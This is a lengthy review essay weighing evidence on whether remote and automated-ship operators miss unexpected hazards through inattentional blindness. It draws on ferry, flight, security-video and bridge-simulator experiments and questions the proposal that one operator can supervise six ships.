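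A narrower dispute concerns the 204 people in the third experiment who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet still located the line slightly better than chance. Eighteen of them also said they were highly confident about which side it had been on, and 14 of the 18 were right. The first reviewer suspects they misread the questions, and expects the effect to disappear without those 14. Nartker and colleagues answer that a person can be sure of having seen nothing and still be sure that, if there was anything, it was on the left. That seems a strained reading of what hurried online participants meant, but the better-than-chance guesses in the larger groups do not depend on it.

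If the reviewer's correction applied in the same proportion to the ferry study, about four of the 16 people who missed the gorilla would have picked up something of it, based on the results for the flashed line, or about one, based on those for the five-second shape. Neither display is similar enough to a camera feed to give a reliable number. Even if some people did pick up something, an impression so faint that it barely improves a forced guess would not make an operator stop a ferry.

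Under-reporting for more ordinary reasons would matter more. Nartker and colleagues point out that people may say "no" because they are unsure whether what they saw counts as unusual, or because they fear that admitting it will make them look inattentive to their task. A ferry participant might have kept quiet about the gorilla for either reason and still have reacted at once to a swimmer. The gaze recordings could help show whether this happened. Someone who recognised a gorilla on a passenger ferry would probably look at it for longer or look back, so several long fixations would suggest that the participant saw it but didn't report it, while a single short one would suggest a real miss.

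### What seafarers think they watch

Gaze is an imperfect guide to noticing, and *Use of Eye-Tracking Technology to Determine Differences Between Perceptual and Actual Navigational Performance* suggests that operators' own accounts of what they watch can also be well off. Before a bridge simulation, 32 seafarers estimated how much they relied on looking out of the window, the radar and the electronic chart to keep track of traffic. They then took charge of a ship in open water with a container ship approaching from starboard, while eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze.

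On average, participants looked at the radar more than they had estimated, and at the window and the chart less. The average differences were under 7.5 percentage points, but some individuals made much larger errors. One overestimated the time spent looking out the window by 32 points, and another underestimated the time spent looking at the radar by 28.

The researchers attribute the gaps to cognitive biases such as overconfidence, but the comparison does not establish this. The seafarers gave their estimates before the exercise, so they were describing their habits rather than recalling that watch. The researchers had also switched off the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and movements, partly to see whether participants would turn to the radar and the window instead. Someone who normally relies on the chart may therefore have had good reason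 to use it less. Viewing time is also an imperfect measure of reliance, since one glance out of the window can answer a question that takes a minute on the radar.

Høstmark and colleagues propose a gaze measure designed for remote operators, the share of gaze points that fall on map screens rather than on video feeds from the ships. Eight experienced navigators, four of whom worked in vessel traffic services, supervised three uncrewed cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord in a 12-minute recorded scenario. They could not intervene, so they said aloud what they noticed and what they would do. Five of the six people with usable recordings looked mostly at the map. When a leisure boat came onto a collision course with one of the ships, the four people whose data were still usable turned mainly to the video.

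Yet in the scenario description, that boat is visible on the map but not in the onboard camera view. The gaze measure would therefore show operators concentrating on the right ship even while they looked at video that did not contain the hazard. The interviews revealed that they had turned to the video to confirm what they had already found on the map. Høstmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure records where people spend time, not how much the information helps their situation awareness. People can look at a badly designed display for longer simply because it is hard to read.

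Research on car drivers offers a way to check whether people took in what they looked at. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi recorded the fixations of people who drove a simulated car either manually or with partial automation, then gave them a surprise two-choice test. A ferry experiment could do the same after the crossing by showing operators two pictures, only one of which had been on their screens. Correct choices would not prove that operators had been fully aware of an object, but they would show whether operators retained anything about it after looking away.

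## Do operators also miss hazards that matter?

Half of the 32 participants in the ferry experiment did not report the gorilla, but a gorilla in a simulator is no danger to a ferry. Operators who ignore it and keep watching the boats may be using their attention well. If so, the experiment shows only that people filter out things that have nothing to do with their task, and the same people might still notice a swimmer or a boat on a collision course. (A real gorilla among the passengers would be an emergency, but the participants knew they were in a simulator.)

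An operator has to take in enough of a swimmer to recognise a person before the importance of the event can make a difference. An operator whose attentional set is limited to boats may never recognise the person. This is a problem for the objection, which depends on people noticing things because they are important.

An attentional set can be a colour, as it was for the viewers who followed one team, or a category such as "suspicious behaviour", which has no single colour or shape. Danger is also such a category. If the objection is right, people who are watching for danger should notice dangerous things, even if they miss odd but harmless ones.

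### The parcel and the pirate

Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested this prediction with security video. Ferry operators also watch camera feeds for trouble as part of their job, though the experiment did not involve ships. The participants were 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored closed-circuit television on duty, and 87 civilians from a British university who had never done so. Each participant imagined being responsible for the security of an outdoor area and described anything threatening aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground.

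The video showed an alley in which four people in dark clothes pushed each other around and appeared to deal drugs, while one of them stole another's bicycle. About 30 seconds in, a woman in light clothing appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she put a suspicious parcel on the ground, looked straight into the camera and left. In the other she wore a pirate hat, an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder, and she looked into the camera and left without putting anything down.

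Afterwards, 66 percent of the participants failed to report the woman and correctly describe what she did or wore. The miss rate was 79 percent for the pirate and 55 percent for the parcel. Näsholm and colleagues had asked 20 other people beforehand to look for the woman, and all of them noticed her, so poor visibility cannot explain these figures.

Relevance therefore helped, but it did not come close to solving the problem. More than half of the people who were watching for threats missed a textbook example of one. The size of the problem depends, however, on what counts as noticing:

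| How Näsholm and colleagues counted a miss | Parcel | Pirate |
|---|---|---|
| No correct description in the questionnaire | 55% | 79% |
| No mention of any background figure in the questionnaire | 24% | 54% |
| No correct description in the live commentary | 70% | 89% |
| No mention of any background figure in the live commentary | 54% | 60% |

Many participants noticed somebody in the background but could not correctly describe what they saw. One described "a man with a saxophone". On a ferry, such a vague impression might be enough if it made the operator look again. It would help less if the operator noticed a harmless part of the scene and missed the dangerous part, as some participants presumably did when they saw a woman but no parcel.

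Participants gave the live commentary while the woman was on the screen, so it helps test whether they noticed her and then forgot. If they had, fewer people should have failed to mention her in the commentary than in the questionnaire, but more did. The commentary probably exaggerates how many people missed her, though, because people can describe only one thing at a time and the instructions asked for threats, which gave them little reason to mention her.

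Näsholm and colleagues also consider whether the parcel was easier to notice because the woman bent down to place it, while the pirate only walked and stood still. They doubt this explains the whole difference, because viewers in a 1999 study missed a gorilla that stopped and thumped its chest about as often as one that just walked through.

The people who missed the parcel were busy describing an assault, a drug deal and a theft, all of which they had been asked to report. Concentrating on a crime in progress is not obviously a mistake for a guard, but it can cause the guard to miss another hazard. Similarly, an operator who sensibly concentrates on steering around a motorboat could still miss a passenger falling overboard.

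Neither experience nor the length of the watch made a significant difference. About two thirds of both the soldiers and the civilians missed the event. The soldiers had one to 19 years of monitoring experience, but their duties probably involved only four to eight hours of monitoring a month. They were also used to military footage, and what they had learned to look for in it may not have helped them watch an alley.

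Some participants watched a video lasting just under two minutes, and others watched one lasting almost 43. The miss rate for the parcel was 58 percent with the short video and 52 percent with the long one. For the pirate, it was 72 and 85 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The extra footage mostly showed an empty alley, so people may have let their attention drift and recovered it when the fight began. On a ferry, there may be nothing similar to regain the operator's attention before a hazard appears.

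Näsholm and colleagues describe an earlier outdoor experiment in which the unexpected event would have mattered to almost anyone. Participants ran behind a man, counting how often he touched his head, and passed a staged fight along the way. At night 65 percent missed the fight, and in daylight 44 percent did. Darkness may account for some of the misses at night, but not for those in daylight. The fight did not fit what the runners were looking for.

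Real hazards are harder to spot partly because they are rare. In a simulated luggage-screening task that Näsholm and colleagues also cite, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The screeners knew what they were looking for, so this was not inattentional blindness. But it suggests that an operator watching for kayaks could still miss one after hundreds of crossings without any.

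### Fast objects and slow ones

How an object moves also affects whether people notice it. Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The visible gorilla*, with three online experiments and 4,493 people. In the first, they showed the original gorilla film and versions in which the gorilla moved differently. Among viewers counting the white team's passes, 63 percent noticed the original gorilla, which took ten seconds to cross the screen, and 77 percent noticed one that crossed in two seconds. The film is now so famous that few viewers know nothing about it, which probably explains why far more people noticed even the slow gorilla than in 1999.

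The other two experiments avoided this problem by using abstract displays. In the last one, 2,020 people counted how often the dots of one colour, black or white, crossed a line on their screens. An extra shape then travelled across the display in either the colour they were counting or the colour they were ignoring. The table gives the miss rates.

| Speed of the shape, relative to the dots | Time on screen | Missed, colour followed | Missed, colour ignored |
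|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 13.3 s | 60% | 86% |
| One half | 6.7 s | 50% | 85% |
| Same | 3.3 s | 39% | 91% |
| Twice | 1.7 s | 34% | 85% |
| Four times | 0.8 s | 23% | 70% |
| Eight times | 0.4 s | 27% | 52% |

People noticed a shape in the ignored colour much more often when it moved fast, even though it was then on the screen for less than half a second. The slowest shape in that colour was in view for more than 13 seconds, yet 86 percent of people missed it. People also missed slow shapes more often than fast ones in the colour they were following. Fast motion can therefore partly overcome an attentional set, and Wallisch and colleagues suggest that this is useful because fast-moving things, such as predators, are often worth noticing. Their explanation is speculative, but the effect is large and was measured in far more people than most studies of inattentional blindness include.

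Wallisch and colleagues found that an object's speed made little difference to whether people noticed it until it was about twice the speed of the objects they were watching. In the Norwegian simulator, boats moved along the canal at about 5 knots and the ferries at 3. The boats were therefore only about 1.7 times as fast, and their speed on the map would hardly have helped a ferry operator notice them. A gorilla sitting on the deck would not have moved across the onboard camera picture at all.

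The geometry of collisions also makes dangerous boats harder to notice. If two vessels on steady courses are going to collide, each stays in the same direction as seen from the other, which is why navigators learn to treat an unchanging bearing as a warning. In a camera picture from the ferry, the dangerous boat therefore stays in nearly the same place and slowly grows, while a boat that will pass safely moves across the picture. One minute before impact, a boat 2.5 metres wide approaching a stationary ferry at 5 knots would span about 0.9 degrees of the camera's view. At 20 seconds, it would still span only 2.8 degrees. Most of the growth comes in the last few seconds, when it is too late to do much.

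The result may not carry over to boats, because these experiments used shapes that crossed the screen without growing. If it does, the motion that attracts an operator's attention will often come from a boat that isn't the hazard. Other hazards, such as smoke filling a cabin or a ship gradually turning off course, also develop slowly.

### Taking control before a collision

Several experiments have put people in charge of simulated ships that were heading towards a hazard. Most recorded whether people acted but did not separately test whether they had noticed the hazard. A failure to act is not always inattentional blindness, because the person may have seen the hazard and left it to the automation, misjudged it, or started to respond too late.

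In the experiment closest to the gorilla study, Veitch and colleagues gave 32 people, probably the same 32, a handover and then a takeover. People performed worse when they supervised three ferries rather than one, when they had 20 seconds to act rather than 60, and when they had no decision support system. Watching for 30 minutes rather than five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Some participants were gamers and others navigators, and neither group outperformed the other.

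Cheng and colleagues analysed the errors in more detail. They measured the time from the moment the second boat set off towards the ferry until the participant switched to manual control. If this took longer than the time available, the boat hit the ferry. Everybody who had 60 seconds took control in time, whether or not they received a warning and however many ferries they were supervising. With 20 seconds, the share who took control in time varied widely:

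| Supervised | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 75% | 0% |

Each of these percentages comes from only a few sessions. Across the experiment, ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, and three ended in a collision after.

The 60-second results are the best evidence from a ship simulator that operators are less likely to miss hazards relevant to their task. Half of the participants in the gorilla study failed to report a passenger who was probably aboard for at least a minute, yet nobody in the collision experiment overlooked an approaching boat for that long. Participants were there to watch for things like the boat, and the ferry had also stopped in the middle of the canal, a clue that something was going on.

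But the boat was less unexpected than the gorilla. The handover came before the takeover, so participants had already dealt with one emergency when they had to detect one unaided, and they had good reason to expect another. The experiment therefore shows how well people notice a familiar hazard when they are on their guard, but not how they would cope with a hazard they had never thought of.

The collisions among participants who had 20 seconds to act are also hard to interpret. Someone who noticed the boat after 12 seconds but switched to manual control after 21 would have collided despite having seen it. Participants supervising three ferries also had to work out which one was in danger, and they may have had another ferry in their main view when the boat set off. Late reaction is the simplest explanation for most of these collisions, although some participants may have looked at the boat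 on the map without noticing it.

Cheng and colleagues tried to measure noticing through the interviews. None of the five factors significantly affected whether participants said they had noticed the danger, even though three of them clearly affected how quickly people took control. The factors may have slowed people's decisions without affecting their noticing. But a person who has just been hit by a boat knows that there was a danger, and may find it hard to say when they became aware of it. Cheng and colleagues call for more objective data on detection. They also assumed that participants were watching their screens and had seen or heard any warning, so their analysis could not reveal cases where participants had not.

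Some operators who took control in time did so with little room to spare. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of a boat and the ferry. Their statistical model estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69 percent when operators had 60 seconds and 20 percent when they had 20 seconds. Some people with a full minute may have noticed the boat late, while others may have seen it early and waited to see whether the ferry would avoid it, but the simulator logs do not show which happened.

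### Judging the automation's plan

In the simplest form of supervision, the automation announces a problem and proposes a solution, and the operator only decides whether the solution is good. Seven second-year deck officers did this in a full-scale bridge simulator. Each supervised an 80-metre container ship through the same eight encounters (56 runs in total), taken from real traffic on Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway. In each encounter, the officer was notified, came onto the bridge and saw the proposed route on an electronic chart. The ship would begin the manoeuvre one to two minutes later unless the officer intervened. Some proposals were deliberately dangerous or poor, and independent experts had judged beforehand which ones called for intervention.

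The officers did well in simple encounters and worse in complicated ones. All seven rightly intervened in one encounter, but in another, five intervened although the experts saw no need. The officers also differed greatly from one another, with one intervening in seven of the eight encounters and another in only two. Those who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than those who did not.

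We can learn little about inattentional blindness from these errors, because the notification had already drawn the officers' attention to the traffic. Officers who let a bad manoeuvre go ahead had probably misunderstood the situation or trusted the system too much. Those who intervened without need may have trusted it too little or been impatient. Several of them explained that they had approved of the proposed manoeuvre and wanted to start it sooner.

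Two of the needless interventions come closer to a failure to notice a hazard. Both brought the ship dangerously near another vessel. In interviews afterwards, the officers were unaware of this and believed they had understood the situation and acted well. They might have overlooked the other vessel while concentrating on the one they were avoiding, but they might equally have seen it and misjudged how close it would come. Eye tracking and questions about which ships they had seen would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

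### Faults that nobody announced

Automation can also fail without notification. Pazouki, Forbes and colleagues warned in *Investigation on the impact of human-automation interaction in maritime operations* (2018) that such failures can have severe consequences for the people in charge. Later experiments at the same university, Newcastle, tested how well seafarers detect them. In *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, Chan (2024) put 50 people, from first-phase cadets to qualified officers, each alone on the bridge of a simulated bulk carrier under autopilot. During each 20-minute exercise, they had to fill in quizzes and forms that imitated the paperwork of a normal watch.

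In one exercise, the rudder jammed at a slight angle after 11 minutes and the ship began to turn. The turn indicator had frozen, but the radar showed the turn, the magnetic compass clicked, and the stars moved past the windows. In another exercise, the gyrocompass, which supplies the autopilot with the ship's heading, drifted by three degrees a minute from the ninth minute, and the autopilot followed it off course. The heading display and radar still showed the ship on its original course. To find the fault, participants had to hear the magnetic compass clicking, notice that clouds or other ships were in the wrong place, or compare the faulty gyrocompass with a second one. In both exercises, an off-track alarm eventually sounded if participants did nothing.

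| Response of the 50 participants | Jammed rudder | Drifting gyrocompass |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted before the alarm | 26 | 8 |
| Reacted after the alarm | 19 | 7 |
| Did not react | 5 | 35 |

Chan attributes the poor result for the gyrocompass largely to automation complacency, in which people glanced at the radar, saw what they expected and trusted the autopilot. What happened after the alarm supports part of this explanation. Of the 24 people who had not reacted to the jammed rudder before the alarm, 19 did so afterwards. For the gyrocompass, only seven of 42 did, although they had about four more minutes. A loud alarm should break through inattention, so the other 35 probably noticed at least the alarm, but then found nothing on their main displays to confirm a problem.

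"Complacency" may be a harsh word, because a conscientious officer who responded to the alarm by checking the heading display would have seen the correct number. The mistake was to rely on instruments that shared a faulty source, which reflects poor understanding of the system as much as poor monitoring. Inexperience does not explain it either, since half of the second and third officers also failed to react.

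The drift is also a poor test of inattentional blindness because it may not have been obvious even to someone paying full attention. The drift was three degrees a minute, or a twentieth of a degree per second, so noticing it required comparing the view with how it had looked some time earlier. Chan had no comparison group that knew about the fault and only had to look for it, so we can't tell how many of the 35 failed because their attention was elsewhere and how many because the signs were too subtle.

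The jammed rudder is a better candidate for inattentional blindness. The signs were plainer, and almost half of the participants had not reacted when the alarm sounded nearly four minutes later. Many of them may have been absorbed in their paperwork. However, the frozen turn indicator could have misled participants who did look up, and the ship's faster turn makes the comparison between the two faults uneven.

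Paperwork may also have affected how participants responded to the gyrocompass drift. Among 28 participants, probably from the same group, all but one of those who completed more than half of the paperwork failed to react to the drift, and that one reacted only after the alarm. The forms may have taken attention away from the ship, or participants who discovered the fault may have left the paperwork unfinished because the fault was more urgent.

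Some participants began to recognise the drift towards the end of the exercise but did not act on it, so Chan's count of people who did not react includes some who had noticed. For a second experiment with 60 people, Chan extended the exercise to 30 minutes, which gave participants 17.5 minutes after the fault began instead of 11. But the gyrocompass drifted by only one degree a minute this time, which made the fault harder to see. Chan again concluded that seafarers had difficulty recognising and diagnosing faults in the automation.

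## Do more ships, heavier workload or longer watches make it worse?

Paperwork may have kept some of the seafarers from reacting to the drifting gyrocompass. Operators of highly automated ships, by contrast, will often go hours without needing to do anything. Researchers have blamed both heavy workload and inactivity for missed events.

According to the overload account, attention is limited, and a demanding task uses up most of it. An operator steering one ferry around a motorboat would have little left to notice smoke on another. According to the underload account, an undemanding task fails to hold attention, so the mind drifts. The psychologists Young and Stanton go further and propose that the capacity for attention itself shrinks during an undemanding task, so a bored operator would have less attention available when something happens.

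The overload account predicts that the miss rate rises with workload, while the underload account predicts that it is high when there is almost nothing to do. If both are right, people miss least at some moderate workload, and a second ship might help a bored operator but harm a busy one. The same person could also face both problems in one watch. According to an article in the shipping magazine Hansa (2021), remote operators can expect to be bored for weeks while they monitor ships that work well, then to get a lot of information at once when an alarm sounds and they try to catch up.

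### Too little to do: evidence from a flight simulator

The most direct test of the two predictions comes from aviation. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues (2017) had 60 non-pilots complete the last five minutes of a landing in a NASA simulator. One group only monitored the automation, a second steered while the automation controlled the speed, and a third controlled both steering and speed by hand. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The screens went blank just before the aircraft landed, and participants answered several questions, including whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. They then repeated the landing, and this time a small plane entered the airspace above the runway.

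| Participant's job | Missed the truck (first landing) | Missed the plane (second landing) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 85% | 45% |
| Steering | 50% | 35% |
| Steering and controlling speed | 75% | 70% |

Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as mental demand, effort and time pressure. In the first landing, the ratings were lowest in the monitoring group and highest in the fully manual group, so the people with a moderate workload missed the truck least. This is the pattern to expect if both accounts are right.

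The evidence on underload is stronger. Kennedy and colleagues report that the steering group did significantly better than each of the others, but with 20 people per group, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04 for the comparison with the monitoring group and 0.19 for the comparison with the manual group. The steering and monitoring groups also differed in more than workload. People who steer have to keep looking where they are going, whereas the monitoring group was told to report deviations in flight path and speed, which may have kept their eyes on the instruments. Some of them may have missed the truck because they were absorbed in those readings rather than because their minds had drifted.

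Both events threatened the landing, so they were more relevant to the task than a gorilla among ferry passengers. But participants had learned from the questions after the first landing that the runway mattered, so the plane was no longer a complete surprise. Among those who had missed the truck, eight of 17 in the monitoring group noticed the plane, compared with two of 15 in the manual group. The monitoring group also rated the second landing as more mentally demanding than the first. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that people monitoring the landing had spare attention and began to use it, while people flying by hand had none.

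If that is right, a warning would help underloaded operators more than overloaded ones. But the difference between eight of 17 and two of 15 is only borderline (p ≈ 0.06). The plane also always came second, so it may have been easier to see than the truck, although the manual group's poor result suggests it was not much easier. Even after the warning, nearly half of the monitors missed a plane in their path. Three people in the other two groups noticed the truck and then missed the plane.

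Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, went back to the first landing and examined the participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort but also with interest and anxiety. People who reported a higher workload had wider pupils, and people with wider pupils were more likely to notice the truck. This suggests that involvement in a task can help people notice things, but that is hard to reconcile with the manual group, who reported the highest workload and did no better than the monitors. The analysis also used the same 60 people, so it does not independently confirm the original result. Kennedy cites an earlier study by Wright and colleagues that found no link between pupil size and noticing in a dull computer task.

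An earlier car simulator experiment that Kennedy and colleagues describe provides some further support. Drivers following automated directions were more likely to miss an event relevant to their driving if they found the task mentally undemanding.

### Supervising one, three or six ships

On ships, the overload account has more support. The gorilla study linked noticing to the number of ferries, and Veitch and colleagues found that people responded worse to an impending collision when they supervised three ferries instead of one. Only one of the ship experiments covered here tested as many as six vessels.

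For the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) tested a prototype remote operation centre at MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute. The 13 participants included maritime students, seafarers and staff from vessel traffic services. Each supervised one, three or six cargo ships in four 30-minute sessions. The first session was uneventful. In the others, a ship approached head-on and broke the collision rules, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or a status light turned red to signal a technical failure. Arholm kept alarms to a minimum, with no sounds or pop-up messages, so participants had to find the problems themselves.

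| Ships supervised | Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | Self-rated workload (lower is lighter) | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| Three | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| Six | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

People with more ships felt busier and less aware of what was going on, although only the difference between one and six ships was statistically significant. Neither reaction times nor the distance by which ships cleared the hazard differed significantly. People with three ships reacted fastest on average, as they would if a moderate workload were best, but each average comes from four people whose times varied widely, so chance could easily have produced this order.

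The ratings are a poor guide to what participants noticed. The two scales were so closely correlated (0.94) that they may have measured much the same feeling. Participants who rated their awareness highly also thought they had performed well, but they did not keep their ships any farther from danger. Someone who never noticed a swimmer cannot lower their rating for missing it, and may sincerely report a complete grasp of the situation.

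Self-ratings are still common. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which Arholm also drew on, to assess people supervising automated ground and air vehicles. It reports that workload rose and fell with the demands of the situation. This link is partly a product of the method, because people using the technique rate how demanding the situation is.

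The behavior of Arholm's participants is more revealing than their self-ratings. Everyone with more than one ship concentrated too long on a single ship at some point, and many of the neglected ships ran aground or collided. Twice, in the session where nothing was supposed to go wrong, a participant with six ships slowed one down by hand, turned to the others, and came back to find it aground. Most participants were slow to notice the red status light at the edge of the workstation, and eye-tracking recordings showed that they seldom looked at it.

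These mistakes fit the overload explanation, but few are clear cases of inattentional blindness. If nobody looks at a light, the layout needs to be improved. Some participants also steered the wrong ship because selecting a ship in the software changed the radar picture but not the controls.

Participants who supervised one ship showed signs of underload. They tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. They rated their own awareness higher than the other groups did, but they did not react significantly faster.

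### An autopilot does not make up for a busy bridge

In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) tested whether automation protects busy operators by reducing their work. In Berlin, 16 students with no boating licence each took a simulated 75-metre cargo ship through a Danish fjord twice, once steering by hand and once with an autopilot. Sound signals interrupted all of them, but half had more and harder interruptions, such as memorising a four-digit number and recalling it a minute later.

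Three times on each route, the simulator froze and hid the scene, and the students answered questions about nearby ships, their own position, water depth and the next course change. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, compares their answers with the true situation, so it does not depend on how aware they feel.

Heavy workload and the autopilot each lowered the students' awareness scores. The autopilot lowered them by a similar amount whether or not the students were busy, so busy students on autopilot scored worst. If the autopilot had freed attention for the rest of the job, busy students should have lost less by using it, or even gained. However, with eight students in each workload group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit of this kind.

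The losses were largest in anticipating what came next. Workload also impaired students' understanding of the current situation, but neither factor significantly affected their overall perception scores, the measure closest to noticing. Müller-Plath and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which assume in advance that an effect can go only one way. With ordinary two-tailed tests, both overall effects would still be significant, but the separate effects of workload on understanding and anticipation would not.

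The anticipation questions asked how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would turn there. A person steering by hand needs to know this, but a person on autopilot can do without it, so the lower scores may reflect a sensible saving of effort. An operator supervising the ship does need this information, because noticing a missed turn requires knowing that the ship should have turned.

The students' attention may also have shifted rather than declined. When the autopilot was on, they were worse at saying how many vessels were within half a nautical mile, although the chart marked those vessels in bright red. They were better at describing buildings and other structures on the shore, which were irrelevant to navigation, but the researchers did not test that improvement for statistical significance. If the improvement is real, an autopilot could help someone spot a swimmer ahead while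 they lose track of the traffic on the chart.

The method does not test for inattentional blindness, because none of the questions was about an unexpected object. A student could have missed such an object and still answered every question correctly. After the first freeze, the students also knew which questions to expect, and Müller-Plath and colleagues suspect that this made their awareness unrealistically good.

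### Where the figure of six ships came from

The proposal that one operator can watch six ships comes from MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015 and studied an uncrewed bulk carrier on deep-sea voyages. It began as a planning figure. Rødseth's March 2014 slides, *Control centre for unmanned ships*, listed one operator per six vessels under "assumptions", along with one supervisor per 30 vessels and one centre per 100.

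*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes two days of trials with four master mariners and a ship's engineer, who took turns in the different roles at a centre built for six ships per operator. Each scenario concerned a problem with one ship, such as an engine fault, heavy weather or a vessel that failed to give way. Coloured flags on the screen were supposed to signal the problems. One operator still missed an alarm while handling several tasks at once, and a participant said they would probably miss alarms that had no sound.

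A harder test followed in May 2015, when participants dealt with alarms on up to two ships at once while also answering radio calls. In *Final Report*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) describe the result for six ships with two simultaneous events as "inconclusive due to limited data analysis", but they provisionally did not reject the hypothesis. They were still confident that their design allowed one person to monitor six ships safely. They based this mainly on questionnaires, debriefings and the participants' apparent success with the tasks, and accepted that more complex events might overload an operator.

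None of the trials that MacKinnon and colleagues describe compared six ships with a smaller number, so they could not have shown how many ships it takes for performance to suffer. They were mostly tests of handovers, so they provide little evidence about whether an operator with six ships would notice something that had not been flagged.

Porathe (2023), who took part in MUNIN, explains in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that the project envisaged six ships per operator on the open ocean with very little traffic. Operators would have fewer ships in complicated waters and probably only one while mooring, so the figure of six was not meant for a busy ferry crossing either.

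Monitoring ships in turn also limits how much attention each one gets. Arholm describes a routine, suggested by MUNIN, in which the operator actively monitors each of six ships for five minutes and then watches all six passively for 30, and notes that the project's report does not explain how the routine was devised or tested. If the operator repeats it every hour and something goes wrong on one ship for one minute without an alarm, the chance that the event overlaps with that ship's own five minutes is 6 in 60, or 10 percent. About four in ten such events would begin and end while the operator was concentrating on other ships. Most of the rest would fall in the passive half hour, when the operator is watching all six ships at once.

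Current practice is more cautious. In July 2025 the company Massterly received approval for a chief engineer to serve one ship from shore, expanded this to two ships per person that October, and began a trial with three in February 2026, according to the Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026). Kongsberg Maritime describes the job as monitoring automation and control systems, so it does not involve keeping a lookout. The navigators are still aboard. Moving them ashore is the next goal, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*.

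SINTEF also describes how a shore crew would supervise several ships. In normal operation, the screens show only the most critical information, and they switch to a full view when a ship runs into difficulty. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over some of them. This arrangement should reduce overload in a handover, but it depends on the system detecting the difficulty.

### Why half an hour says little about a shift

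Longer watches have made little difference in the experiments so far. Neither the gorilla study nor the security-video study linked noticing to watch length, and in the collision experiment, longer monitoring affected performance only slightly. These results don't show that operators can safely watch all day.

A 30-minute session covers about 6 percent of an eight-hour shift. Arholm describes a classic experiment by Mackworth in which people watched a clock for occasional skipped seconds, and their performance dropped sharply after about half an hour. This was a decline in vigilance, not inattentional blindness, but if vigilance fades on that schedule during a watch, both 5-minute and 30-minute sessions would mostly sample the period before the decline.

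Short sessions are also too eventful. Participants who come to a laboratory for an afternoon can guess that the researchers have planned something, and everyone in the collision experiment faced two emergencies, whereas an operator at work might go weeks without one. Participants also have little time to develop trust in the automation. Most of Arholm's participants still doubted the simulated collision avoidance, and in the head-on encounter only two waited long enough for it to act. After a few hundred uneventful crossings, they might have watched it less closely.

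The simulator studies also did not test fatigue or night work. To avoid night work, MacKinnon and colleagues suggested a chain of control centres around the globe, which would pass ships from one to the next so that operators always worked in daylight.

Comparing 5 minutes with 30 is not a good test of the underload account. In the NASA simulator, 85 percent of the people who only monitored the landing missed the truck after about five minutes. If underload can take effect that quickly, both groups of ferry operators may already have been underloaded, and the comparison would show only whether another 25 minutes made matters worse. Boredom does seem to build up, since four of Arholm's 13 participants said after half-hour sessions that they could not do the job for more than an hour.

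## Does experience in navigation or gaming protect against it?

In Britain, the training and certification requirements for crewed vessels also apply to people who operate uncrewed workboats remotely, according to the guidance note *MGN 703*. A certificate shows that its holder can navigate, but good navigators are not necessarily good at noticing unexpected things. In the ferry study, whether participants were navigators or gamers had no detectable effect on whether they reported the gorilla.

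### Why experience might help, or get in the way

The usual argument for experience is that practice makes a task easier, which leaves more attention for surprises. Näsholm and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had practised the main task missed fewer unexpected events. A navigator who can tell at a glance that two boats will pass clear of each other may notice smoke on the deck while a beginner is still working out which boat has to give way.

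Experts also know what belongs in a scene. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) reports Mack and Rock's finding that people noticed common words such as "the" more often than rarer ones such as "ant", and a smiling face more often than a scrambled one. If meaning helps people notice things, a misplaced buoy might catch a navigator's attention but not a gamer's. Navigators would have no such advantage with a gorilla on a ferry, which both groups know is out of place.

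Gamers might have a different advantage. Action games require players to follow many moving objects across a wide screen and respond fast, so regular play might train people to spread their attention or shift it quickly. Gamers are also used to switching between views of a simulated world, rather than looking out of a window as navigators do.

But practice can narrow attention. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, point out that experts learn which features are useful and may disregard the rest. Their attentional set is then more selective than a novice's and may exclude something unexpected. For example, a navigator who has learned to ignore wave crests might also miss a swimmer's head among them. Ekelund and colleagues add that experts may be more conditioned to focus on the main task, while younger novices may be more alert and better at multitasking.

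### What a comparison of navigators with gamers leaves out

The ferry study did not test people who had neither navigation nor gaming experience, so it cannot show whether either kind of experience protects against inattentional blindness. Suppose half of the navigators and half of the gamers missed the gorilla. If 75 percent of people with neither background would have missed it, both kinds of experience may be protective. If 50 percent would have, neither is protective, and if 25 percent would have, both may do harm.

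The navigators were probably older on average than the gamers, and Robson and Tangen cite evidence that inattentional blindness can increase with age. Age could therefore have cancelled out a real benefit of seafaring experience.

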